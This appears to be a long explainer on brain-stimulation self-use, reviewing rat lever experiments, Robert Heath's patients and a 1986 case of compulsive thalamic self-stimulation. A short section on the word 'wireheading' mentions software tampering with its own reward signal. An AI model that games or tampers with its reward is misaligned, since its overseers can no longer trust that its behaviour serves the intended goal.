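# Do brain-stimulation patients escalate or habituate when stimulation lifts their mood?

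## Brain stimulation, mood, and the rat experiments behind the fear of runaway use

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), surgeons place thin electrodes in a chosen area of the brain, and an implanted battery unit sends electrical pulses through them. Neurologists use it mainly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders. Psychiatrists have tried it on far fewer patients, for obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression. Their targets include the nucleus accumbens and the ventral capsule/ventral striatum, neighbouring reward-related areas deep in the front of the brain. Stimulation there can lift a person's mood, sometimes within moments of a change in the device's settings.

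A few patients have controlled their own brain stimulation. The evidence on whether they kept turning it up, settled at some level, or found that the mood lift wore off is mostly from single cases and small series. The expectation that nobody would ever stop is older than most of those cases and comes from experiments on rats. From 1954 onwards, experimenters watched rats press a lever thousands of times an hour for a brief current to the brain, in some cases while they went without food.

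### How a DBS system works

The electrode is an insulated lead with several bare metal contacts near its tip, often four. Current leaves the lead only at the contacts the clinician has switched on, and switching to a contact a few millimetres away can change which nerve fibres the pulses reach. A wire under the skin connects the lead to the battery unit, which generates the pulses and usually sits below the collarbone. The clinician adjusts the unit wirelessly with a handheld device or tablet called a programmer. The main settings are the amplitude (the strength of each pulse, in volts or milliamperes), the duration of each pulse, and the frequency (commonly somewhat above 100 pulses per second). Many patients also get a simpler controller that lets them switch the stimulation off or change the amplitude within limits set by the clinician.

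In *On the neural computation of utility*, a review of the animal work, Shizgal explains that raising the amplitude, or strength, of the current reaches more neurons, while raising the frequency makes the same neurons fire more often, because each neuron within reach fires about once per pulse. In rats, the strength of the reward seems to depend only on the total number of firings in a given time, so a hundred neurons that fire ten times each are as rewarding as twenty that fire fifty times each. Amplitude is therefore the closest single measure of dose, but frequency also matters, and two patients at 3 milliamperes may be getting quite different amounts of stimulation.

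Most clinical DBS is continuous, meaning that the pulses run all day at a fixed setting, whatever the patient does. In self-stimulation, the person or animal triggers the current, for example by pressing a button or turning a dial. If the effect fades for a patient on continuous stimulation, the patient can get more stimulation only by asking the clinician.

### Patterns of use over time

The terms for patterns of use describe how three things vary for one user over days or months: the stimulation amplitude, how often the user triggers the stimulation, and the effect the user feels.

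| Pattern | Amplitude | Frequency of use | Felt effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Rises, unless use rises instead | Rises, unless amplitude rises instead | May take any course |
| Plateau | Settles below what the device allows | Settles below what the device allows | Continues |
| Habituation (some sources say tolerance) | Unchanged | May take any course | Falls and stays down |
| Short-term fading | Steps to a new setting, then stays flat | May take any course | Jumps at the step, sinks within hours or days, jumps again at the next step |
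| Satiation | Unchanged | Drops for a while, then resumes | Intact when use resumes |
| Runaway use | High or rising | Escalates until it crowds out eating, self-care, relationships or duties | May take any course |

Anyone who sees the patient only once, a few days after an adjustment, cannot tell short-term fading from habituation without another change of setting. Runaway use is the only pattern that the three curves cannot establish alone, because it also depends on what the use displaced. Two hundred presses a day is at most escalation if the patient still eats, works and sees friends, but it is runaway use if the patient has stopped washing. The 1986 report of a pain patient who stimulated herself all day therefore matters as much for its account of her household as for what it records about the device.

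Habituation and escalation can occur together, and the first can cause the second. In a hypothetical example, a user wants to lift their mood by 6 points on some scale. Each milliampere initially gives 3 points, so the user chooses 2 milliamperes. If the brain then grows less responsive, the user needs more current to get the same lift.

| Month | Points per milliampere | Amplitude the user chooses | Felt effect | Felt effect if the amplitude had stayed at 2 |
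|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

The user has both escalated and habituated, because the amplitude has doubled and the original setting now has half its original effect. The user still feels as good as on the first day and might truthfully report that nothing has changed. A second user whose response never weakens and who also moves from 2 to 4 milliamperes would go from 6 points to 12. The two users' amplitude records would be identical. Only returning to the old setting or asking how the person feels would show whether a user is making up for a weakening effect or wants a larger one.

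Suppose also that the first user's device can deliver at most 5 milliamperes and that the response falls to 1 point per milliampere. The user would then need 6 milliamperes but could get only 5. The amplitude curve goes flat because the device has reached its limit, so this is not a plateau in the sense defined above. A clinician's cap on the patient's controller would flatten the recorded curve in the same way.

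### Rats at the lever

The discovery began when James Olds, a psychologist then at McGill University, stimulated the brain of a rat that could walk about freely. He had more or less expected the current to act as a punishment. But according to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999), when he used a handheld button to deliver a quarter of a second of current, the rat kept going back to the place where it had received the last shock. He and his colleague Peter Milner then tested the effect in a Skinner box, a small cage in which an animal can operate a lever for a reward. Their 1954 report, *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, started this line of research, and newspapers soon wrote of a "pleasure area" in the brain.

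*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) gives the fullest early account of how often the rats pressed. When a rat stepped on a pedal, it received a current of 5 to 100 microamperes for at most half a second, and it had to let go and press again for more. With the current disconnected, rats pressed about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay in front of the only opening in the box, and about five times an hour or less after that. With a rewarding electrode, they pressed 200 or more times in the first hour. At the best sites, they learned within a minute or two and then pressed once or twice a second.

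How rats responded to stimulation depended on where the electrode was. In an early sample of 76 electrodes spread over the midbrain and forebrain, 36 made rats seek the current, 11 made them avoid it, and 29 did neither. At rewarding sites, Olds recorded up to 7,000 presses an hour in part of the midbrain and often about 5,000 in the posterior hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps to govern hunger and other drives. He recorded 400 to 1,100 in the anterior hypothalamus and only about 200 at the front of the forebrain.

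The effect of raising the current depended on where the electrode was. At some sites, the pressing rate climbed steadily as Olds raised the current. In the middle hypothalamus it rose, dipped and rose again, apparently because the stimulation had spread to neighbouring tissue where it is unpleasant. In part of the septal area (a forebrain region near the midline), the rate reached its maximum at the threshold current of 10 microamperes and stayed there up to 150.

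Brain stimulation could be a very strong reward. Olds made rats cross an electrified grid between two levers, with three stimulations available at each, and raised the shock to their feet until they stopped crossing. Well-fed rats tolerated far stronger shocks for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food tolerated for a meal.

Olds then tested how long the drive would last. Rats with one hour a day at the pedal usually pressed at a steady rate throughout the hour, and kept to that rate for as many days or months as he tested them. When he left the pedal on for 48 hours, the results differed by electrode site. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate. Olds reasonably attributed the sleep to exhaustion rather than satiation. But a rat with a septal electrode pressed about 1,000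 times a day whether it had access to the pedal for one hour or all 24. The popular account of the experiments omits the septal result.

### When rats chose the lever over food

To show self-starvation, an experiment must let a hungry animal choose between food and stimulation. Two groups reported such experiments in 1965. Spies found that rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus preferred stimulation to food even after long deprivation, while rats with rewarding electrodes elsewhere did not. Routtenberg and Lindy let rats press freely for food or for current, and the animals with the most potent electrodes gave up what Shizgal describes as their only daily opportunity to eat. The feeding schedule contributed greatly to that result. A rat with constant access to food can press for a while and eat later, but these rats could not make up a missed meal until the next day, when the stimulation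 lever was available again.

Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, examined the effect most carefully. They implanted electrodes in 22 rats, dropped six that pressed too little, and set the current for each of the remaining 16 to the level that produced the fastest pressing without convulsions or disturbed movement. The rats then went without water for 23½ hours a day and learned to earn it by pressing a lever in a daily half-hour session. For four days, a second lever on the opposite wall offered brain stimulation at the same time. After a rest, the experimenters repeated the procedure with food. They counted a rat as depriving itself if, on every day of the choice, it worked for water or food at less than half its earlier rate and showed no sign of recovering.

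Eight of the 16 did so, giving up both water and food almost completely, while the other eight kept up their intake of both. In seven of the self-deprivers, the electrode tip was in the medial forebrain bundle, a dense tract of fibres that runs through the lateral hypothalamus. In the eighth, it was in the midbrain area where the tract converges. None of the other eight had an electrode in the bundle. The self-deprivers had also pressed faster before any food or water was at stake, and Rossi and Stutz concede that their design cannot separate the effect of electrode site from that of reward strength.

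The experimenters also ran a test that bears directly on DBS. They had recorded the timing of each rat's self-stimulation. Later they switched off the stimulation lever and played the recording back, so that the rat received current in the same daily pattern without doing anything to get it. The rats kept working for food and water. They had neglected both earlier because they had a lever to press for stimulation, not because the current itself suppressed hunger or thirst.

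This finding somewhat weakens a more recent claim. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* reports on rats that received continuous stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle for up to six weeks, at settings like those used in patients. They lost weight at first, stabilised within one to three weeks, and then gained weight while stimulation continued. The paper presents this as an unambiguous refutation of the old idea that the reward of such stimulation trumps the need to eat. The result is good evidence that the stimulation itself does not make animals starve, which is reassuring for anyone receiving it continuously. But these rats had no lever, and Rossi and Stutz had already found that rats without a working stimulation lever keep eating. The experiment therefore does not test the older claim, which was that rats choose stimulation over food.

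In a longer lever test, Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, gave one rat access to the current around the clock for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute over the whole period, or about 840,000 in total. The experimenters ended the session and saw no evidence that the rat would have stopped. A rat cannot live 20 days without water, so this one must have drunk, and very probably eaten, between bouts. This is the best animal example of use with no sign of stopping that did not lead to starvation. It suggests, though only from one rat, that round-the-clock access is less dangerous than making a rat choose between the lever and a single short meal.

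Rats also pursue stimulation less under other conditions. Shizgal reviews studies in which experimenters required more presses per reward, and rats then took much less stimulation. When food is available only in the test chamber and requires more presses, rats work harder and largely maintain their intake. Thirsty rats chose stimulation over water just after a free sample of the current, but chose water when there was no sample. In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017) let rats choose between sugar pellets and stimulation at various frequencies, and the animals either preferred the sugar or had no preference. Rats did starve themselves for stimulation, but in experiments where the electrode was in the right fiber bundle, the current was set to produce the most pressing, one press earned a reward, and the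 rats could not postpone their meal.

### Does the reward wear out?

Writers often say that rewarding brain stimulation produces neither tolerance nor satiation. These are separate claims, and the animal evidence for them differs.

"No satiation" is false as a general rule, because Olds's septal rats slowed down drastically when he extended their hours, but it holds up well for the hypothalamus. Shizgal and his colleague Kent Conover found a plausible reason. When they let large amounts of sugar solution collect in rats' guts, the solution lost much of its appeal, and some animals even found it unpleasant. The appeal of the stimulation fell far less or not at all. When they depleted the rats of sodium, salt water became much more attractive, but the stimulation did not. They proposed that the electrode's signal enters the brain after the stage at which the body's state adjusts the value of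 a reward.

At some sites, though, the body's needs do affect self-stimulation. Olds found sites where hungry rats pressed more than full ones, and one site where a castrated rat pressed only while it had enough testosterone. When the hormone ran low, the rat ignored the lever at every current he tried. But researchers have since found an absence of satiation with a cleaner method. *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* describes an experiment on mice whose dopamine neurons had been made sensitive to laser light. The mice quickly learned to press for five-second bursts of light and showed no sign of satiety.

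The evidence for "no tolerance" is weaker than it looks, because it rests largely on the steady pressing that Olds saw over months with strong currents of 60 to 100 microamperes, well above threshold. Shizgal reports that the value of stimulation to a rat rises steeply with its strength at first and then levels off. At a current on the flat part of that curve, an animal could lose much of its sensitivity and still press as often. A better test is whether the weakest effective current rises over time. Olds had one useful animal for this test, the septal rat whose pressing reached its full rate at 10 microamperes. It produced the same curve every day for eight months, which is evidence against habituation at that site. Olds also found satiation in the septal area, so satiation can occur without habituation, as the definitions allow.

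That rat is only one animal, and rats on the daily schedule had about 23 hours off between sessions, while a patient on continuous stimulation has no time off. The 20 days of Valenstein and Beer's rat come closer to a patient's situation, but the rat's average rate of pressing cannot show whether each press was as rewarding on the last day as on the first.

Other results suggest that the response to stimulation can grow. In *Optogenetic mapping of feeding and self-stimulation within the lateral hypothalamus*, rats that could earn laser stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus worked for more of it after extended exposure, both when they had to touch a spout and when they only had to go to a particular place. The more likely explanation is that the stimulation had become more attractive to them. But they may have sought more because its effect was shrinking, as the invented user did, and rats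 can't report which was the case.

The same limit applies to the third curve, felt effect, throughout the animal work. Press rates show how hard an animal will work for the current, but not whether it feels good. Shizgal argues that the reward signal can steer behaviour without reaching awareness. The rat experiments are therefore much better evidence about use than about mood. They show that use is intense under some conditions and can last for weeks. They don't rule out a patient whose mood lift disappears within a month, or one who keeps pressing long after the lift has gone.

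### Where the word "wireheading" comes from

Science fiction writers adapted the rat experiments to human characters. The American author Larry Niven is usually credited with the "wirehead", an addict who runs a small current into the brain's pleasure centre through a socket in the skull. Wireheads appear in his stories from the late 1960s onwards. One story from 1969, later titled *Death by Ecstasy*, starts with a man found starved to death under the current, apparently by his own choice. The practice became known as "wireheading".

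The term then spread to philosophy and artificial intelligence, where it no longer requires an electrode. It now means acting directly on one's own reward signal instead of on what the signal was meant to track, and it covers software that tampers with its own reward as well as people with electrodes. Niven's addict corresponds to the eight rats in Rossi and Stutz's experiment that gave up food and water. The term does not reflect the other eight, which had the same lever and the same half-hour to eat but did not give up food and water.

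## Robert Heath's patients with buttons, New Orleans, 1950s to 1972

Robert Heath, the psychiatrist who founded Tulane University's department of psychiatry and neurology in New Orleans, gave several of his patients a button that let them stimulate their own brains. His group had begun stimulating patients' brains in 1950, four years before Olds and Milner published their rat experiments. Unlike the rats, Heath's patients could say how the current felt. According to *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000), the work lasted three decades and involved about 100 patients. For almost twenty years nearly everything written about it was admiring, and sharp public criticism began only in the early 1970s. The published reports of self-stimulation cover very few of these patients.

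Heath first used the method on people with schizophrenia and later on people with other conditions. Most of them came from the back wards of state mental hospitals, according to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, which draws on a 1986 book by two journalists. Heath's team drilled through the skull, guided electrodes to chosen sites and left them in place, at first for a few days and later for years. According to HedWeb's *The Orgasmic Brain*, they stayed in longer because a few pulses did not cure anyone, so Heath wanted to be able to stimulate the same patient again at intervals.

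Heath's favourite target was the septal region. He used the name loosely, and his electrodes probably reached part of the nucleus accumbens, which would make these patients more comparable to present-day DBS patients than one would expect from the name. He believed that activating the brain's pleasure system would drive out rage, despair and pain. *Brain Stimulation to Treat Mental Illness and Enhance Human Learning* (Mancini, 1986) quotes his description of patients who looked brighter and more alert under septal stimulation and abruptly went from condemning themselves to talking optimistically. The change lasted through the stimulation and "for at least a few minutes after".

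In those sessions the experimenter decided when the current flowed. Once patients had the button, Heath could also see how often they chose stimulation.

### The two men of 1963

Heath's group published two papers on self-stimulation in 1963. Bishop, Elder and Heath (1963) applied the rat method to people in *Intracranial Self-Stimulation in Man*, a three-page report in *Science*. The same three followed it with a chapter, *Attempted control of operant behavior in man with intracranial self-stimulation* (1964), on whether the current could control what a person did. Heath's own paper, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), describes what two patients said while stimulating various parts of their brains.

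In *Physical Control of the Mind*, the physiologist José Delgado (1969), who was also implanting electrodes in patients at the time, summarised two cases that are almost certainly these. By Delgado's account, one man with narcolepsy, an illness that causes sudden bouts of sleep, received a portable stimulator with a button for each of several points in his brain. A built-in counter recorded his presses over 17 weeks. He pressed the septal button most. He said it made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. It also greatly relieved his narcolepsy.

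The other man had psychomotor epilepsy, in which seizures disturb awareness and behaviour. Delgado writes that this patient also enjoyed septal stimulation, which often brought on sexual thoughts, and that he too pressed the septal button at a higher rate than any other.

Other writers usually say that the button the second man pressed most sent current to his thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, and that this made him irritable. He kept pressing because each press seemed to bring him close to a memory he could not quite recover. This version fits the main finding of Heath's 1963 paper much better than Delgado's does. Heath concluded that patients will stimulate some regions at a high rate "for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response". He would probably not have concluded this if both men had simply pressed most where it felt best.

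### Why a press count does not measure enjoyment

Even in Delgado's account, the narcoleptic man had at least three reasons to press the septal button. It felt good, and it kept him awake, which would be a strong reason for someone who falls asleep without warning even if the pleasure vanished. It also seemed to bring him close to an orgasm that never came, so he could have kept pressing out of frustration. The counter would record presses the same way for all three reasons. If the story of the elusive memory is right, the epileptic man had a fourth reason, trying to recall that memory, and it outweighed the pleasure from his other buttons.

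A high count therefore shows that a person wanted to press again. It doesn't show that he liked what he got.

A very satisfying stimulus can also produce few presses. Delgado describes a separate group of 65 patients with schizophrenia or Parkinson's disease. Clinicians tested 643 electrode contacts in these patients, mostly in the front part of the brain, and sorted the contacts by the patients' reactions.

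| Reaction | Contacts | Did patients want more? |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed, at ease, sometimes a little sleepy | 360 | Not mentioned |
| Clearly in a good mood, with slight euphoria | 31 | Sometimes |
| Euphoria beyond normal limits, laughing out loud | 8 | Yes |
| Pleasure on some occasions, displeasure on others | 38 | Not mentioned |
| "Orgasm" | 3 | No, for a variable time afterwards |
| Anxiety, sadness, fear or another unpleasant reaction | About 200 | Not mentioned |

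Stimulation at the three "orgasm" contacts satiated patients. They enjoyed the current, said they were completely satisfied and for a while wanted no more of it. If they had held a button, they would probably have pressed it less for these contacts, which were among their most satisfying, than for sites that were merely pleasant or tantalising. The narcoleptic man's septal site seems to have had the opposite effect, producing a build-up without release, and he pressed the button for it more than for any other site.

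The table also suggests that patients ask for more current at few electrode sites. Delgado mentions such requests at only 39 of the 643 contacts, about 6 per cent, and strong euphoria at eight. Reports of self-stimulation probably over-represent these sites, because a patient who feels only slightly relaxed makes a less interesting case to report.

Heath concluded that patients can press a button frequently for reasons other than pleasure, but popular accounts tend to leave this out. The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies*, which uses Heath's patients to introduce a worry about AI systems, describes people who felt extreme pleasure and an overwhelming compulsion to repeat it. Some of them may well have felt both.

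### The man known as B-19

Heath's best-known patient was a 24-year-old gay man whom the publications call B-19. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) reports that he had temporal lobe epilepsy and had been hospitalized repeatedly for chronic suicidal depression. Heath also wrote about him that year in *Pleasure and Brain Activity in Man*.

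Heath ran the experiment to change the patient's sexual orientation. The patient agreed to take part while in police custody for possessing marijuana. Heath paid a prostitute to have sex with the patient while the team stimulated his septal region. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* calls him "consenting", but a suicidal man in custody was in a poor position to refuse. The study is now one of the most notorious episodes in the history of conversion therapy.

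B-19 had electrodes in several brain regions, and for limited periods Heath gave him a unit to stimulate them himself. He soon concentrated on the septal region. According to the second 1972 paper, as quoted in Scientific American, he stimulated it 1,200 times in a three-hour period, 1,500 times on another occasion and 900 times on a third. He reported pleasure, alertness, warmth towards others and sexual arousal. Each time the staff took the unit away, he protested and pleaded for a few more presses. An online profile, *Robert Heath*, quotes a stronger description from the paper with Moan, in which B-19 reached an "almost overwhelming euphoria and elation" and the staff had to disconnect him despite vigorous protests.

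If all three sessions lasted three hours, B-19 pressed between 300 and 500 times an hour, or once every 7 to 12 seconds. That is hard to explain as an effort to stay in a good mood, because Heath had seen the brightening from septal stimulation outlast the current by at least a few minutes. If it lasted three minutes in B-19, 20 presses an hour would have kept it going, and he pressed 15 to 25 times as often. Either the presses added up to something much stronger than the brightening Heath had described, as the report of overwhelming euphoria suggests, or he was pressing partly for the sensation of each burst, or because the current kept arousing him without satisfying him. In any of these cases, his sessions are weaker evidence about lifted mood than they first appear, and the same doubt applies to the narcoleptic man.

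Still, B-19 is the clearest case from Tulane of a person who liked the stimulation and did not want it to stop. His reports of pleasure, his choice of site and his protests are consistent. After three hours he showed no sign of satiation.

### Did these patients settle at moderate use?

One reassuring reading of the Tulane record is that people with a button use it a fair amount and get on with their lives. No patient starved, and B-19 pressed at most 500 times an hour, while Olds's rats pressed 5,000 or more times an hour at the best sites. The narcoleptic man carried his stimulator for 17 weeks, and Delgado mentions a medical benefit but doesn't mention him neglecting anything else. Delgado adds that some mental patients had used portable stimulators to treat their own depression "with apparent clinical success".

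B-19 does not fit the plateau pattern, which, as defined earlier, requires the user to settle below what the device allows. He never stopped of his own accord in any session that Heath described; the staff stopped him. His rate also does not look low compared with that of rats with electrodes in a similar place. Olds's septal rat took about 1,000 stimulations a day, even with the pedal available for all 24 hours, and B-19 passed that number within a single session on two of the three occasions. The comparison is rough, since a press that delivers a longer burst needs repeating less often, but it does not support the idea that people are naturally more restrained than rats.

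The narcoleptic man is a better test case, because he had the button for months and could presumably have pressed it at any hour. But Delgado ranks the man's buttons by their totals and gives no weekly counts. A man who pressed 50 times a day throughout would have ended with roughly the same total as one who rose steadily from 10 to 90 or fell steadily from 90 to 10. And if he pressed mainly to stay awake, he had a natural point at which to stop, which someone seeking a better mood might not have. A steady rate would then show that he needed about the same amount of help with his sleepiness each week.

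Delgado describes the depressed patients with portable stimulators in one sentence, without numbers or names. He was also an enthusiast for the technology and subtitled his book *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*. These patients may have been the most relevant of the whole period, but his description is too brief to support any conclusion.

The opposite reading, that B-19 was a human version of the starving rats, goes just as far beyond the evidence. Runaway use depends on what the stimulation displaces, and there is little to displace in a supervised three-hour session. Rossi and Stutz could detect self-deprivation in half an hour because they made thirsty rats choose between the current and their only water of the day. Heath gave B-19 no such choice, and his three sessions totaled about nine hours, compared with the 480 hours Valenstein and Beer gave their rat.

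The sessions also don't show whether B-19 was escalating. The counts of 1,200, 1,500 and 900, if Heath listed them in order, rose by a quarter and then fell by 40 per cent, but three numbers can't establish a trend. The button controlled where and when the current flowed, and the experimenters set its strength. A patient who wanted a larger effect could only press more often, so the most direct sign of escalation, a rising amplitude, could never have appeared. Habituation is equally hard to judge, because that would take ratings of the same stimulus weeks apart, and Heath chose to follow B-19's sex life afterwards instead. He claimed that B-19 stayed heterosexual and had a ten-month affair with a married woman, but a later review of his work gives reason to doubt this. Heath seems not to have pursued whether B-19 went on missing the button.

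Elliot Valenstein, of the 20-day rat experiment, became one of Heath's sharpest critics. In his 1973 book *Brain Control* he accused Heath and other implant researchers of sloppy work and exaggerated results. In a later interview quoted in Scientific American, he said that Heath had lacked controls and read what he wanted into the data. The obvious control is a button that delivers no current but is presented in the same way as the real one. Some of the pressing at Tulane may have come from boredom, curiosity or a wish to please the doctor, and a dummy button would have shown how much. B-19 had particular reason to please because he was in custody when he joined. His protests are harder to explain that way, since a man trying to please the staff would more likely have handed the unit back when they asked for it. But we know about the protests, too, only from Heath and Moan's account.

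## The pain patient who stimulated herself all day (1986)

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986), published in the journal *Pain*, reported on a 48-year-old woman in New York who had a brain stimulator at home for about three years. She could set the amplitude herself with a dial, whereas B-19 had his button for only a few hours at a time and Heath's team set the strength of the current. Hers is the clearest human case of runaway use, although she sought an erotic sensation, not a better mood.

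### Her pain and the two electrodes

The fullest retelling of her history is *The Erotic Button*, an essay in the newsletter A Chemical Mind. It is dramatised and gets at least one fact wrong, placing the electrode on the left side of her brain. Portenoy's group places it on the right, which fits the tingling she felt down her left side, since each half of the brain handles sensation from the opposite half of the body.

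According to the essay, a herniated disc at the base of her spine had left her with constant back pain and sciatica. Surgeons removed bone from four vertebrae and later cut nerve fibres in her spinal cord. She also tried antidepressants, acupuncture, cognitive behavioural therapy and electrical stimulation through the skin. Nothing worked for long, though methadone, an opioid, just about kept her functioning.

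She also had a history of dependence. io9's *The Curious Case of a Woman Addicted to Her Brain Implant* calls her an alcoholic who was known to take more of her opioid painkillers than her doctors recommended. An anonymous 2009 blog post, *woman addicted to brain implant*, describes her as heavily addicted to alcohol and opioids.

Her first electrode, implanted around 1979, was in the inner rear part of the right thalamus. It sent a warm flush down her left side and relieved the pain for six months, then stopped helping. The doctors left it in place, unused. Four years later they tried the ventral posterolateral nucleus (VPL), the part of the thalamus that relays pain signals from the spinal cord to the cortex. *Network targets for therapeutic brain stimulation* describes it as the thalamic target for pain in the body or limbs, so this was a conventional choice. The pain again became manageable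 for a few months.

### From a discovery to all-day use

Soon after the second operation, she noticed that the current also produced erotic sensations. According to a passage from the paper reproduced by Mind Hacks, she found that the sensation grew stronger if she ran the stimulator continuously at 75 per cent of its maximum amplitude, with frequent short bursts at the maximum. She became strongly aroused but did not reach orgasm. She kept stimulating herself even though she developed neurological and behavioural symptoms at the maximum and had several attacks of abnormally fast heartbeat.

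When her use was most frequent, she stimulated herself throughout the day and neglected her personal hygiene and her family. She turned the dial so often that she developed a chronic ulcer on her fingertip. She frequently tampered with the device to increase its amplitude. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she demanded it back after a short break. In the two years before the report, she also had frequent attacks of anxiety, feelings of detachment from herself, bouts of compulsive water drinking and "virtually complete inactivity".

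*The Erotic Button*, a dramatised essay, adds that she eventually stopped eating. That would make her case closely resemble that of the starving rats, but the passage from the paper mentions only that she neglected her hygiene and family, so the claim needs a better source.

Even without it, her case meets the definition of runaway use, because her use escalated and displaced her self-care and family life. Her requests for limits set her apart from B-19, who protested when the staff took his unit away, with no record that he ever asked them to take it. She could see, at least at times, that she would be better off with less stimulation, but she could not keep her use down for long.

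### What the doctors measured

Portenoy and colleagues examined her with the current off and on.

| Measure | Change during stimulation |
|---|---|
| Vital signs and pupil size | Increased |
| Left side of the body | Became weak and lost sensation |
| Cortisol and the hormone that triggers its release | Rose |
| Growth hormone | Fell |
| Verbal functions | Got worse |
| Visuospatial processing | Improved |
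| Glucose use in the brain | Rose in both thalami and both hemispheres, which removed a deficit on the right |
| Brain waves (EEG), and the brain's electrical responses to touch and sound | Unchanged |

Her wider pupils and the rise in cortisol, a stress hormone, show that the current aroused her body, but not whether she enjoyed it, because fear and sexual excitement can both cause these changes. The unchanged EEG makes it less likely that her sensations came from seizures.

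*The Erotic Button* gives some of the test scores. Her IQ was 99 shortly before and shortly after the second operation, and 11 points lower when Portenoy's group tested her three years later. Her memory score fell much further, from about 96 to 64, and rose only to 73 with the current on. The essay attributes the decline to damage from the stimulation. That may be right, but alcohol, opioids, excessive water drinking and two years of inactivity could each have contributed.

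The measurements also make it unclear how much of her neglect came from pursuing the stimulation and how much from the current itself. The ulcer, the tampering and the demands for the device leave no doubt that she pursued the stimulation. But the current weakened half her body and impaired her verbal abilities, and someone who received it all day from a machine she could not control might also have stopped washing and looking after a family. Rossi and Stutz's playback test separated the two effects, but nobody could make that comparison for this woman.

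Portenoy's group concluded that the case "establishes the potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation". The wording is suitably narrow.

### Did the effect wear off?

The pain relief wore off with both electrodes, which is habituation as this report uses the term, unless her underlying condition was getting worse. *The Erotic Button* describes her as needing more and more stimulation after the pain came back, so her later use cannot have been mainly for pain relief.

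The evidence about the erotic sensation is indirect. She may have tampered with the device because she needed more current for the same effect or because she wanted a stronger effect. Either way, she had not settled at a comfortable level, or she would not have tried to exceed the device's limit.

Her habit of running the device at 75 per cent is some evidence against steady habituation, because she would probably have raised the continuous setting to 100 per cent if the sensation had been weakening month by month. But the maximum gave her frightening symptoms, which may be the only reason she didn't stay there.

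The bursts could instead mean that each increase in stimulation gave her a surge that faded within minutes, so she had to turn the dial down and up again to get another. According to the essay, she turned it every few minutes and wore a sore into her finger, whereas someone who wanted a constant dose could have left it at one setting. Short-term fading would explain her constant use without any lasting loss of effect. This is a guess, because testing it would require minute-by-minute ratings from her at a fixed setting.

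### Did she enjoy it?

In their 2008 review *Affective Neuroscience Of Pleasure*, the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach argue that the patient may not have got much pleasure from the stimulation. They distinguish "liking", the pleasure a reward gives, from "wanting", a motivational pull that the brain attaches to a reward and to whatever surrounds it. The two usually go together, but they think brain stimulation can produce wanting without liking. A person would then feel driven to turn the dial again without getting much pleasure from it or even expecting any.

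The review relies on her own description of a session in the clinic. The erotic sensations often came with "an undercurrent of anxiety", she was extremely thirsty and drank a lot, and she felt alternately hot and cold. The review finds no evidence of distinct pleasure in this, and it interprets B-19's case the same way. He wanted to press again and wanted sex, but Heath never quoted him as exclaiming that the current felt nice. *The Erotic Button* later quoted Berridge as saying that "no one would sign up for such an electrode if advertised by her description".

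The essay also describes an experiment by Berridge and David Nguyen that shows how much wanting can differ from pleasure. A rat that gets a shock from a metal rod normally buries the rod under its bedding. The experimenters used light to stimulate reward circuits in rats' brains whenever the rats came within two centimetres of the rod. These rats kept going back to touch it, and some chewed it while it shocked them. They ignored a lever that would have stimulated their brains without a shock. Once the brain stimulation ended, they buried the rod as other rats do.

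This makes a pure "wanting" explanation of the woman's behaviour possible, but there are two reasons to doubt it. First, Portenoy's group called her early response "pleasurable", in the passage that Mind Hacks reproduces, and Berridge and Kringelbach do not discuss that word. Second, the rats lost interest in the rod as soon as the stimulation stopped, while she demanded her stimulator back after a break, when the current was presumably off. Whatever drove her after the break may have been a memory of pleasure, or a learned craving, which Berridge's theory also allows for in drug addiction. *The Erotic Button* attributes her demands to withdrawal symptoms, but the passage from the paper does not mention any.

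The two descriptions may differ because they come from different times. She found the stimulation pleasurable soon after the operation. The session in which she was anxious and thirsty took place in a clinic, probably years later, after anxiety attacks had become part of her daily life. Most likely, she liked the sensation at first and liked it less over time, even as she used it more. But the essay says she called it "pleasant discomfort", which would also fit an experience that was mixed from the start.

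### Her history, the electrode and the dial

Her long history of alcohol abuse and of exceeding her opioid dose probably contributed to her compulsive self-stimulation, but her experience with an earlier electrode is evidence that this history was not enough to cause it. With much the same history, she had stimulation in another part of the thalamus for six months, and *The Erotic Button* records no compulsive use of it. When the pain relief stopped, she let the device go dormant. The difference seems to be what the second electrode made her feel. This comparison is the most informative part of the case, but it depends on the essay, which does not make clear whether she could adjust the first stimulator as freely as the second.

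The VPL mainly relays bodily sensation and is not one of the classic reward sites from the rat experiments, although *Network targets for therapeutic brain stimulation* notes that the sensory thalamus also projects to cortical areas involved in emotion. Other people with electrodes there used very little current. *Neurosurgical Treatment of Pain* describes early patients whose pain disappeared for hours or days after a single session, so two or three sessions a day kept it away. Those patients wanted only to be free of pain, which gave them a natural point at which to stop.

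Her sensations may have depended on exactly where the contacts lay in or near the nucleus. io9 mentions another patient who had a sexual response to thalamic stimulation, a man with Tourette's syndrome who had erections when he used his stimulator. It does not report that he used it compulsively.

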